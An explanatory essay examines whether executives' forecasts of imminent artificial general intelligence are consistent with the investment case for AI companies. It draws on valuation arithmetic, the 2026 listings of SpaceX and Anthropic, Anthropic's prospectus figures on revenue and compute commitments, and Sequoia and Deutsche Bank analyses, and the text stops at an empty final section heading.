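# Why claims of imminent artificial general intelligence are hard to reconcile with the investment case built on them

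## What have AI leaders promised, and what are investors buying?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. Several companies say their goal is to build it, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Their leaders say that AGI is close, in some cases two or three years away. The field also depends on investors' money, and the two largest stock market listings on record, both in 2026, were of companies that build AI. Critics think the forecasts are hard to reconcile with the fundraising, because investors may do badly whether AGI is near or far off.

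### What the word covers

People who forecast AGI do not all mean the same thing by it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, traces one early definition to 1997. That definition was written in the context of international security and covered machines that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. The best-known definition today, from the charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018, uses the labour market as its standard: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention economically valuable work or autonomy.

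Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI", and his definition is more demanding. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) covered when it came out in January 2026, describes a model more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to writing. The model does not need a body, but it must be able to use a computer as a remote worker would, finish tasks that take days or weeks on its own, and run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

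AGI also has a financial definition. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft, its early backer, had agreed to treat AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

A system could pass one of these tests and fail another. One slightly better than the average clerk, salesperson and programmer might satisfy OpenAI's charter without approaching a Nobel laureate in anything. A system that proves theorems beyond any mathematician, but that no firm would trust with its accounts, would meet part of Amodei's standard and still fall short of OpenAI's. The profit test is even less closely tied to capability, since a narrow product with enough customers could pass it, while a brilliant system that competitors copied within months might never do so. That difference matters most to investors, because AGI in the charter's sense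 is defined by what machines can do, which does not determine who earns what from them.

### When they say it will arrive

Many of the most quoted forecasts come from Amodei and four others: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind; Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI; and Masayoshi Son, whose Japanese investment group SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest backers.

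The 2023 remarks in the table come from public appearances by Hassabis at a Wall Street Journal conference, Amodei on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast and Son at SoftBank's annual corporate event. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Altman's and Amodei's remarks from early 2025. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) followed Hassabis's forecasts through 2026, and Kanchwala reported the latest of them in English in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Altman's most recent remark is from a podcast released on 6 December 2026, which Sanders (2026) wrote up for Newsweek in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

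| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hassabis | AGI perhaps a few years away, maybe within a decade | Wall Street Journal conference |
| August 2023 | Amodei | Two or three years to a model that resembles a well-educated person in conversation | Patel's podcast |
| October 2023 | Son | AGI within ten years | SoftBank event |
| April 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than any human around the end of 2025 | AI Now Institute |
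| February 2025 | Altman | Systems that "start to point to AGI are coming into view"; no date | Barfield |
| By March 2025 | Amodei | "could come as early as 2026" | Barfield |
| March 2025 | Hassabis | Five to ten years | AI Now Institute |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI possibly "as little as 1–2 years away", possibly much further | Amodei |
| April 2026 | Hassabis | Very likely within five years | 澎湃新闻 |
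| June 2026 | Hassabis | Three to five years, give or take a year at most | 澎湃新闻 |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years | Kanchwala |
| December 2026 | Altman | "on the eve of the singularity"; no date | Sanders |

The rows differ in how they define the goal and how firmly they date it. Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which is stricter than "most economically valuable work". His range of dates has moved earlier, from 2030 to 2035 in March 2025 to late 2028 to late 2029 in October 2026. Amodei gives an early date but explicitly admits that it may be wrong. In the January essay he put "a decent chance" on one to two years and "a very strong chance" on the next few. The date in Musk's older forecast has passed.

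Altman's statements are the hardest to test. Sanders describes the singularity as a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to control or comprehend, and it has no agreed threshold. On the same podcast, Altman conceded that it is hard to have a strong intuition about how quickly much smarter models could do things. In an earlier Forbes profile, excerpted in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. Jensen Huang, the co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, has gone further, saying that AGI is already here.

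### How the companies raise money

Building large models takes more computing power than donations can pay for. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2019 it created a new legal structure that could take investors' money. In *The OpenAI Mission*, two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, presented this as a way to pursue safe AGI and "in particular to raise more capital". The sums have since grown enormously. Anthropic alone has roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing power in future years, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

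Most of the early money comes from venture rounds, in which a company sells new shares privately, at a negotiated price, to funds and other large investors. The headline valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares. OpenAI's round of March 2026 raised $122 billion and put the company on course for a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new cash. The investors in that round therefore bought a little under 7% of the company, and the valuation applies the price they paid to all the other shares.

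AI companies also raise money from the companies that supply their computing. Alongside its stock market listing, Anthropic (2026) sold about $26 billion of non-voting shares to seven firms: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. All of them make chips, rent out data centres or do both. A supplier can gain from sales as well as from the shares, since the AI company may spend part of the money on the supplier's products. Its purchase is therefore weaker evidence of the shares' value than an outsider's would be.

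Companies also borrow. An ordinary lender receives only the agreed interest, however well AGI turns out, so it cares mainly about whether the borrower survives. Convertible notes are loans that can turn into shares. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of the accounting for such notes. Mowshowitz explains that the company's value had risen, which made the notes more valuable to their holders, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss.

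The last route is a public listing, or initial public offering (IPO), in which anyone can buy shares. A company that lists in the United States must first file a prospectus, the S-1, with the securities regulator, and is legally liable for misstatements in it. Three companies that build AI went public or began the process in 2026.

SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. It initially raised $75 billion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that the total reached $85.7 billion after the underwriters (the banks that run the sale) used their option to take extra shares. Rockets and satellites make up much of SpaceX's business, so its valuation is a poor guide to what investors think of AI alone.

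OpenAI announced in the same month that it had confidentially submitted an S-1. The company said it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that OpenAI now intends to list in 2027.

Anthropic filed on 26 October and priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its initial range of $70 to $78. It sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the most raised in any IPO. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which counts both existing shares and those that employees and others have rights to receive. Some published totals are larger. The underwriters' option brought the public sale to $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders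 the rest, and adding the suppliers' $26 billion gives $119.5 billion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the resulting market value at roughly $1.75 trillion.

For that money, the public got about 6% of the company and very little say in how it is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states on its cover that a single share held by the company's seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Buyers of ordinary shares get mainly a claim on future profits.

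### What a share is worth

A share has value because the company may one day pay its owners, through dividends or by buying shares back. An investor who plans to sell before then still depends on those payments, because the next buyer will be paying for the same prospect. The textbook method of valuing a share is to estimate the profit available to shareholders in each future year, reduce each estimate to allow for delay and risk, and add up the results. A profit expected in t years is worth that profit divided by (1 + r)^t today, where r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors demand from an investment this risky. For example, $100 expected in ten years is worth about $39 today at a discount rate of 10%, and about $25 at 15%.

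Suppose, for illustration, that investors want a return of 10% a year and expect profits to grow by 4% a year forever. A price of $1.5 trillion is then fair if the company can give its owners $90 billion next year and 4% more each year after that. For comparison, Anthropic's entire revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. If the first payment comes only ten years from now, it has to be about $212 billion. This delay is one reason investors would value a three-year forecast and a ten-year forecast very differently, even if both came true. At the same 10%, a payoff ten years away is worth roughly half as much today as the same payoff three years away.

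These are averages over many possible futures, and an average can be far from the most likely result. Imagine a company with a 95% chance of being worth $0.5 trillion and a 5% chance of being worth $20 trillion, both discounted to today's money. The larger figure is about four times the value of Apple, the most valuable listed company in November 2026. The average is just under $1.5 trillion. An investor who pays that price has a 95% chance of losing about two thirds of the money, but the price is still fair because the small chance of a $20 trillion outcome accounts for about two thirds of it. Such investments also appeal because a shareholder can lose no more than the purchase price, while the possible gain has no such limit. A fund that holds many of these stakes can afford to see most of them fail.

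Prices built this way are very sensitive to beliefs about unlikely events. If the chance of the $20 trillion outcome falls from 5% to 2%, with everything else unchanged, the company is worth about $0.9 trillion, a drop of nearly $600 billion. Investors can't determine from accounts or sales figures whether 2% or 5% is right, so what the company's leaders say about the future can have considerable influence on their estimates.

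## What exactly is the contradiction supposed to be?

When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". That line headed a summary of terms that Altman sent to Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI about $38 million. Altman also assured Musk in a March 2019 email that investors understood they should never expect a profit. Musk later sued over OpenAI's turn towards profit, and Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight* reports that he testified to reading only the summary's headline. His money manager, Jared Birchall, testified that he had thought it unrealistic for a profit-making company to ask for donations.

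By 2024 OpenAI's website carried a longer version, which gave as a reason that it might be hard to tell "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI also wrote that investors could lose everything they put in, and that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* points out that the company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". heise's *Investments are donations* is therefore too generous when it treats the remark about money as the whole point of the notice and says OpenAI was not warning of business failure. Much of the notice would have suited any risky company controlled by a charity, and only the remark about money concerns AGI.

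That remark is still hard to reconcile with what OpenAI was offering. In its 2019 announcement of the new structure, OpenAI promised investors and employees a capped return "if we succeed at our mission", which was to build safe AGI and see that everyone benefited. Investors would therefore collect their return in the very situation where, according to the notice, nobody could say what money would be for.

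In the same year, an interviewer for StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, asked Altman what OpenAI's business model was. He replied that the company would ask its AI to work it out, and people laughed. When Erik Torenberg of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz retold the story to him in late 2025, in the firm's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, Altman stood by his answer. He said people took such remarks neither seriously nor literally, and perhaps they should do both. He added that OpenAI had more than once asked a current model what to do and got an insightful answer that its staff had missed.

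Taken literally, the answer meant that in 2019 OpenAI had no plan for paying investors unless it first built a very capable AI. Given the notice, investors could not be sure of a return even if OpenAI did build AGI.

OpenAI has stopped making that offer. In October 2025 it moved all its owners to ordinary stock, which grows in value with the company's success, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and the page no longer carries the donation notice. But AI leaders have continued to voice the doubt behind the notice. Fortune (2023) quotes Altman saying he could imagine many ways in which AGI "breaks capitalism", a month after Microsoft invested $10 billion. Just after SpaceX's listing in June 2026, Musk said that money "will stop being relevant at some point in the future" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*).

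### Three separate arguments

Critics who contrast such remarks with the fundraising may be making any of three arguments. These arguments support different conclusions, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The dilemma is about investors' returns. If AGI is not near, the spending may never be repaid, and if it is near, shareholders may not keep the gains. If the argument succeeds, the shares are a bad purchase at their current price. It has no bearing on anyone's honesty, since a chief executive can be sincere or dishonest whether or not the shares are overpriced.

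Forecasts of AGI have a credibility problem because they can be worth a great deal of money to the people who make them. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it had filed for a listing. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that Altman published a long post about the company's vision alongside the announcement. He and Jakub Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, wrote that they wanted to give everyone on earth a personal AGI. They also expected AI systems, working with human researchers, to do a considerable share of OpenAI's research by March 2028. 赵颖, in *OpenAI官宣IPO后，Altman发文阐述“三大目标”*, saw clear public relations value in the post's message about sharing power widely, given that the company was preparing to sell shares.

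Forecasts like these may be especially useful for persuading technology investors. The technology writer Brian Merchant argues that much of Silicon Valley's investor class had grown used to backing promises of scale and grandeur over sound business plans. If he is right, a founder can raise more money by talking about AGI than by presenting a modest plan with reliable margins.

Listeners should give a forecast less weight when the forecaster gains from making it than when they have nothing to gain, though how much less is a hard question about interested testimony in general. The forecast may still be true, because someone who really saw AGI coming would also want to tell investors. The incentive also changes with the audience. Altman played down profits in 2019 when he was writing to a donor who cared about the charity. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in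 its prospectus, where omitting a danger can lead to lawsuits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the filing of roughly 300.

The third argument concerns a mismatch between belief and conduct. Critics say the leaders would behave differently if they really expected AGI in a few years. For example, OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave its non-profit foundation a warrant, which is a right to receive significant additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This would be a strange thing to negotiate for if everyone involved were sure that shares would be meaningless by 2040.

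Raising money is consistent with believing that AGI is near, though critics often treat the two as contradictory. AGI is expensive to build, and a leader who thinks it is three years away needs the money sooner than one who thinks it is thirty years away. Fortune (2024) reports that Altman told Stanford students he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year, provided it could pay the bills: "we're making AGI. It's going to be expensive". Someone who cares mainly about building AGI can sensibly sell shares that a buyer who cares mainly about profit should refuse. Altman came close to saying so in October 2026. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he put the mission ahead of the share price and said of a possible drop, "then it falls".

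So even a sound dilemma would show only that investors were making a mistake, or were giving money away as they were invited to in the 2019 notice. It would not show that the leaders had contradicted themselves.

### The dilemma as a chain of premises

"AGI will arrive within three years" and "this company's shares are worth buying" are consistent claims, because both could be true. For example, AGI might arrive in 2029, and the company that built it might sell its services at a profit and pay dividends, with courts still enforcing property rights. That scenario is coherent, however likely or unlikely it is.

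To get a real inconsistency, a leader would have to add a third claim, such as that money will be useless once AGI exists. The remarks above stop short of that. Musk gave no date, and OpenAI wrote only that money's future role may be hard to know. The critic therefore has to argue from premises about what would actually happen to investors:

1. Either AGI will arrive in time to affect the returns on money invested today, or it will not.
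2. If it does not, AI companies will earn too little to justify the price that investors paid.
3. If it does, shareholders will keep too little of the gains to justify that price.
4. Therefore investors will get a poor return in either case.

Anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept the conclusion. The argument also does not depend on how likely AGI is, which makes it attractive to critics who do not want to argue about timelines.

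Premise 1 is trivial as long as "AGI" means the same thing throughout the argument, but its meaning tends to shift. A critic may defend premise 2 by imagining AI that barely improves on today's chatbots, and premise 3 by imagining machines so powerful that they upend the economy. AI could also fall between these extremes, doing a great deal of paid work while companies, customers and courts carry on much as before. That could be the most profitable outcome for shareholders. This middle case falls under premise 2 if the critic sets a high bar for AGI and under premise 3 if the bar is low, and whichever premise has to cover it becomes harder to defend.

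Premise 2 has serious support. *'We could hit a wall'* (2026), a Guardian article, reports the view that nothing short of AGI would justify the spending now planned. It also cites the Bank of England's October 2025 warning of a possible "sharp correction" in share prices because of high valuations of AI-linked companies. Altman told interviewers at Andreessen Horowitz that OpenAI would not be expanding so aggressively if today's model were all it had, though it would still expand somewhat because it could not meet existing demand. His plan therefore depends on better models, but not necessarily on AGI. Whether the companies can earn enough from such models has to be judged from their accounts.

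Critics defend premise 3 by arguing that competitors might drive prices down, a government might seize the technology, a profit cap might send the gains elsewhere, or money might matter less. The 2019 notice supports only the last of these, and weakly, because being unsure what a payoff will be worth is different from expecting it to be small. On the other hand, if machines do most of the work, people can no longer rely on wages, and owning things becomes more important. *Keeping capital is the challenge* agrees that capital will probably matter more after AGI, but adds that today's investments will keep their value only if reliable information remains available.

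Both premises also depend on the price. Microsoft's investment in early 2023 put OpenAI on track for a valuation of $29 billion. By March 2026 it was valued at $852 billion, about 29 times as much. Profits that would disappoint someone who invested at the later valuation could delight someone who invested at the earlier one, so the claim that AI is a bad investment can't be tested until the critic names a price.

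An individual investor can also escape the dilemma by selling before the bad outcome arrives. If belief in AGI spreads, early buyers can make large profits by selling to later ones, whether or not AGI ever comes. This doesn't work for investors as a group, because someone has to own the shares at the end, but it helps explain why a person who half accepts the dilemma might still buy.

### Expected returns

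The dilemma can also be put as a sum. Let p be the probability that AGI arrives in time to matter, A the payoff to the investor if it does, and N the payoff if it does not. Then:

expected return = p × A + (1 − p) × N

Here "return" means the total the investor gets back, including the original stake. Both payoffs are discounted to today's money, so an investor who puts in 100 should want at least 100 back on average.

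Suppose an investment of 100 returns 300 if AGI arrives and 60 if it doesn't, and the chance that it arrives is 30%. The expected return is 0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × 60 = 132, so the investment is a good one, even though the investor has a 70% chance of losing 40. Now suppose the technology, its timeline and the value it creates are the same, but shareholders receive only 100 if AGI arrives. The expected return falls to 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72, and the investment is a bad one.

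The table repeats the calculation for other values of p, keeping N at 60.

| Chance of AGI (p) | Expected return if shareholders get 300 | Expected return if they get 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84 | 64 |
| 30% | 132 | 72 |
| 60% | 204 | 84 |
| 90% | 276 | 96 |

In the middle column, the investor breaks even at a p of about 17%, so whether to buy depends on when one expects AGI. In the right-hand column, no forecast can make the investment attractive, because shareholders would only get their 100 back even if AGI were certain.

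Whether news of imminent AGI should raise the share price also depends on the difference between A and N. Each extra percentage point of p adds a hundredth of (A − N) to the expected return. With payoffs of 300 and 60 that is 2.4, and with 100 and 60 it is 0.4. If shareholders would do worse with AGI than without it, the figure is negative, and a chief executive who convinced investors that AGI was closer would give them a reason to sell. In that case the forecasts would conflict with the investment case. Investors who pay more when they hear that AGI is near must think A is larger than N, or expect to sell to someone who does.

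Even if AGI is very valuable to the world, the people who invest in it may not profit. In *Will all this AI investment pay off?*, the blogger sergey sets out the view that AGI would be worth so much, perhaps a quadrillion dollars or ten, that any amount of investment leading to it is worthwhile. That may be true for humanity as a whole, but an investor's return depends on how much of the value reaches the company, and how much of the company's share reaches its owners.

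Published estimates suggest that AGI could be worth far more than its investors would receive. The journalist Garrison Lovely, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites the economist Anton Korinek's estimate that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion globally. Using Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share, Lovely values the company at $30.9 trillion. Under the profit caps then in place, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of the total.

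If AGI would give shareholders the full $30.9 trillion in today's money, a chance of AGI of a little under 3% would justify OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, even if the company were worth nothing without AGI. If shareholders kept only 1% of that sum, about $309 billion, even certainty of AGI would justify less than half the valuation. Disagreements about how much shareholders would keep can easily affect the valuation more than the difference between a cautious forecast of AGI and a bold one.

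A also depends on the chance that a different company builds AGI first. Suppose the shares pay 300 if the company wins the race and nothing if a rival does, so an investor who is right about AGI can still lose the whole investment by backing the wrong developer. If the company has a one in three chance of winning, A is 100, the same as if it were sure to win and its owners kept a third of the 300.

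Suppose we add the middle case described earlier. There is now a 50% chance that AI disappoints and the investor gets 60, a 30% chance that it becomes very profitable without transforming the economy and the investor gets 250, and a 20% chance of an AGI so disruptive that the investor gets only 50. The expected return is 30 + 75 + 10, or 115. The investor loses at both extremes, as the critic says, but the shares are still worth buying. To defend the dilemma, the critic has to show that the middle case is unlikely or that it pays badly too.

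The sum leaves out two things that could change an investor's decision. One is that a payoff of 100 may be more useful in some futures than in others. Someone whose job AGI would destroy might accept an average return below 100 for shares that pay well when wages collapse, much as homeowners buy fire insurance even though they lose money on it on average. If AGI made almost everything cheap, the same payoff would matter less.

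The other omission is that investors rarely have to commit everything at once. They can put in some money, see how the research goes and then decide whether to continue. Economists call this a real option, and it is valuable because an investor can stop after bad news. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, apply a model of this kind to the pursuit of AGI, treating breakthroughs and setbacks as sudden jumps. The average size and frequency of the jumps determine how much time and money it is best to invest, and they conclude that this may be too much of both. The option to stop is worth less to a company that has already committed to buying computing power, since it must pay even if the news is bad.

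Testing the dilemma therefore means estimating N, A and p. N depends on what AI companies can earn from products that fall short of AGI. If N is at least the price of the shares, premise 2 is false. A depends on competition, law and politics after AGI arrives, and premise 3 is false if shareholders would keep enough to cover what they paid. Most public attention goes to p, but it affects whether the shares are worth their price only if one payoff is above that price and the other is below it.

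## Do investors' returns depend on AGI arriving soon?

The best-known argument that investors' returns depend on AGI arriving soon comes from David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital. In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), he estimated how much revenue AI would have to generate to repay the money going into data centres. He started from Nvidia's data-centre sales, which were heading for $150 billion a year. Chips make up about half the cost of an AI data centre, and buildings, power and other equipment make up the rest, so he doubled the figure to $300 billion. He doubled it again because he assumed that the companies that rent this computing power and sell AI products need a 50% profit margin. Each year of spending at that rate therefore required about $600 billion of sales to final customers.

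By 2025 companies were talking about data centres that would draw 100 or even 250 gigawatts. Cahn, in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, judged that only AGI could justify capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) on that scale. He thought Microsoft and Amazon were mostly trying to get customers to use existing models, but that Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, were building so much that only a bet on AGI could explain it. The Guardian article that calls AGI a keystone of the industry's financial promise reports the same view in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent support.

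Much of Cahn's evidence is now out of date. He put annual revenue at a little over $12 billion for ChatGPT and $5 billion for Anthropic. He also believed that progress in new models had tapered off and that prominent researchers were pushing back their dates for AGI. Anthropic's revenue has since grown more than thirteenfold, and Hassabis, for one, has brought his date forward. But spending has grown too, so the gap that worried Cahn may not have closed.

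His sum can be updated for 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect combined capital expenditure of nearly $800 billion this year, according to a Deutsche Bank note summarised in 新浪网's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026). That figure already includes buildings and power, so it only needs doubling for profit margins, which puts the revenue needed at about $1.6 trillion. This estimate is high, because some of the money will go on things other than AI, such as warehouses. The bank expects the AI industry outside China to take in just over $200 billion this year.

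Equipment bought in 2026 will earn money for several years, so comparing $1.6 trillion with $200 billion exaggerates the problem. Spread over a five-year life, the required sales come to $320 billion a year for the 2026 purchases alone. But if the five companies kept spending $800 billion every year, AI customers would eventually have to pay about $1.6 trillion a year.

### What Deutsche Bank concluded

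In its October 2026 note, Deutsche Bank also estimates the cost of training an AGI-level model. The bank assumed that training would take 10^30 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform, though nobody knows whether that number is right. To finish in four months on Nvidia's current Vera Rubin chips, a developer would need about 7.8 million of them and 26 gigawatts of power, and the hardware would cost about $900 billion. If present trends in technology and cost continue, the hardware would cost about $200 billion by 2030, and the training run itself about $20 billion. The run costs far less than the hardware because the owner can use the chips for other work before and after it.

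A company that builds a data centre in the hope of AGI and doesn't get it can still use the data centre to run ordinary AI products or rent it to others, which weakens the idea that data centres are purely a bet on AGI. Without AGI, the owner's earnings would depend on demand for those products.

The bank thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human experts, could arrive before 2030, but does not treat this as a firm forecast. Its base case for AI investment does not require superintelligence. The bank argues that companies are adopting AI about three times as fast as they adopted the internet, mobile phones and cloud computing, and that this alone could support long-term growth. The note is therefore evidence against Cahn's conclusion, even though its $900 billion figure seems to support it.

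Deutsche Bank's researchers used to be less optimistic. *The AI boom is unsustainable unless tech spending goes 'parabolic'* (Edwards, 2025) reports that they thought it highly unlikely that spending could keep accelerating as the boom required. Spending has kept rising for more than a year since. Fortune (2026) reports that the bank's Jim Reid said in July 2026 that measurable productivity gains from AI were probably still years away. Customers can pay for AI well before national statistics show any benefit, but they are unlikely to keep increasing their spending for a decade if the benefit never comes.

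### What Anthropic earns now

Anthropic's filings are the best available evidence on what a leading AI company can earn from today's AI. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, roughly thirteen times as much as a year earlier. Just over half of that, $16.96 billion, came in the third quarter, which is $68 billion at an annual rate (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Growth has slowed sharply. Revenue rose 132% in the first quarter, 144% in the second and 47% in the third, each compared with the quarter before, according to CNBC figures quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

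The accounting for convertible notes produced most of the $104 billion net loss, including $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion lost in the first half of the year. The operating result, which leaves out the notes, interest and tax, is more useful. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million in the first half and $567 million in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion over nine months.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on computing power under short-term contracts, which are significantly more expensive than its multi-year ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

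So the company is close to breaking even while spending heavily on future models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent serving customers. Anthropic makes a large margin on each sale, unlike a company that loses money on every sale and would need a technical breakthrough to survive. It chooses to spend that margin on research, though competition may leave it little alternative.

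### What it has promised to pay

Press reports have given very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments. The October prospectus left the total blank, so journalists added up the contracts themselves, and they did not all include the same ones.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) combined $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 or 2027 with $125–150 billion of contracts starting between 2028 and 2031. It separately listed another $125.2 billion in rent for data centres that partners will build and manage for Anthropic. Kahn added chip leases to cloud purchases of at least $475 billion, for a total of up to $750 billion. Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion.

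In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. This included deals signed after the end of September. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about thirteen times Anthropic's current annual revenue.

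Anthropic's payments are spread over almost two decades. It must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver that capacity.

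Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. At the end of June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Most business customers pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic is trying to move large customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum payments, in exchange for lower prices. It reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that a typical group of customers spends about nine times as much as the same group did a year earlier, but many of those customers could also cut their spending quickly.

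If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, next year's compute payments alone would exceed it. From October 2026 to the end of 2030, the company would take in about $289 billion and owe $452 billion for computing, a shortfall of about $163 billion. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing, and the public offering and the sale to suppliers brought in nearly $118 billion more. Covering the shortfall would leave about $86 billion for more than four years of wages, marketing and everything else, with another $449 billion of commitments still ahead. Shareholders would probably lose most of their money.

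The commitments therefore make returns without AGI much more uneven than at an ordinary software company. Moderate success might pay well, but stagnation would be very costly. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay its bills if growth is slow. Several months later, Anthropic agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX, so it is unclear how much of that caution remains.

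### Does the prospectus depend on recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" in this way, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. If his reading is right, Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on something close to what Cahn described.

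This dependence would still be narrower than Cahn's. If no company manages to automate AI research, Anthropic won't fall behind by failing too, and can go on selling Claude. Recursive self-improvement also isn't the same as AGI, because a system might do excellent AI research and still be unable to do most other paid work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes closing the loop as a stage in which AI agents could become capable enough to build and train models themselves, and dates it only "20XX?". But according to Rijo, Anthropic added in the November amendment that its internal estimates and expectations for future models indicate that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for adding safeguards as models become more capable. Meeting it would not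 mean that the loop had closed, because AI could speed up research dramatically while people still directed it.

Anthropic says it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash to pay for its computing power, and it expects its growth rate to decline over time. Faster AI research could help it cover that cost if the research produced models that customers wanted, but so could better sales, cheaper computing or new uses for its existing models.

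### OpenAI and the cloud companies

OpenAI filed its own prospectus confidentially, so no comparable current accounts are public. In November 2025, Altman said OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected to end that year with annual revenue of about $20 billion. Those commitments were 70 times the expected annual revenue, compared with 13 times for Anthropic now. Altman's figures are more than a year old, and Anthropic's revenue has changed a lot in that time. But if OpenAI's ratio is still anywhere near 70, its investors need far more growth than Anthropic's.

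The large cloud companies are better protected. Amazon has retail, Alphabet has search advertising and Microsoft has office software, so each would survive if its AI spending earned nothing. Their shareholders could still lose a great deal. Deutsche Bank says the companies' capital expenditure has begun to exceed the cash their operations bring in, so they are borrowing more to pay for it.

Suppliers also depend on the AI developers more than they may seem to. Much of the revenue meant to repay the cost of new data centres will come from Anthropic, and Forlini reports that some suppliers may help finance Anthropic's payments, potentially with $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. An investor who avoids Anthropic's shares and buys Google's is therefore still exposed to the risk that Anthropic's customers stop paying.

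### What a buyer at $1.5 trillion needs

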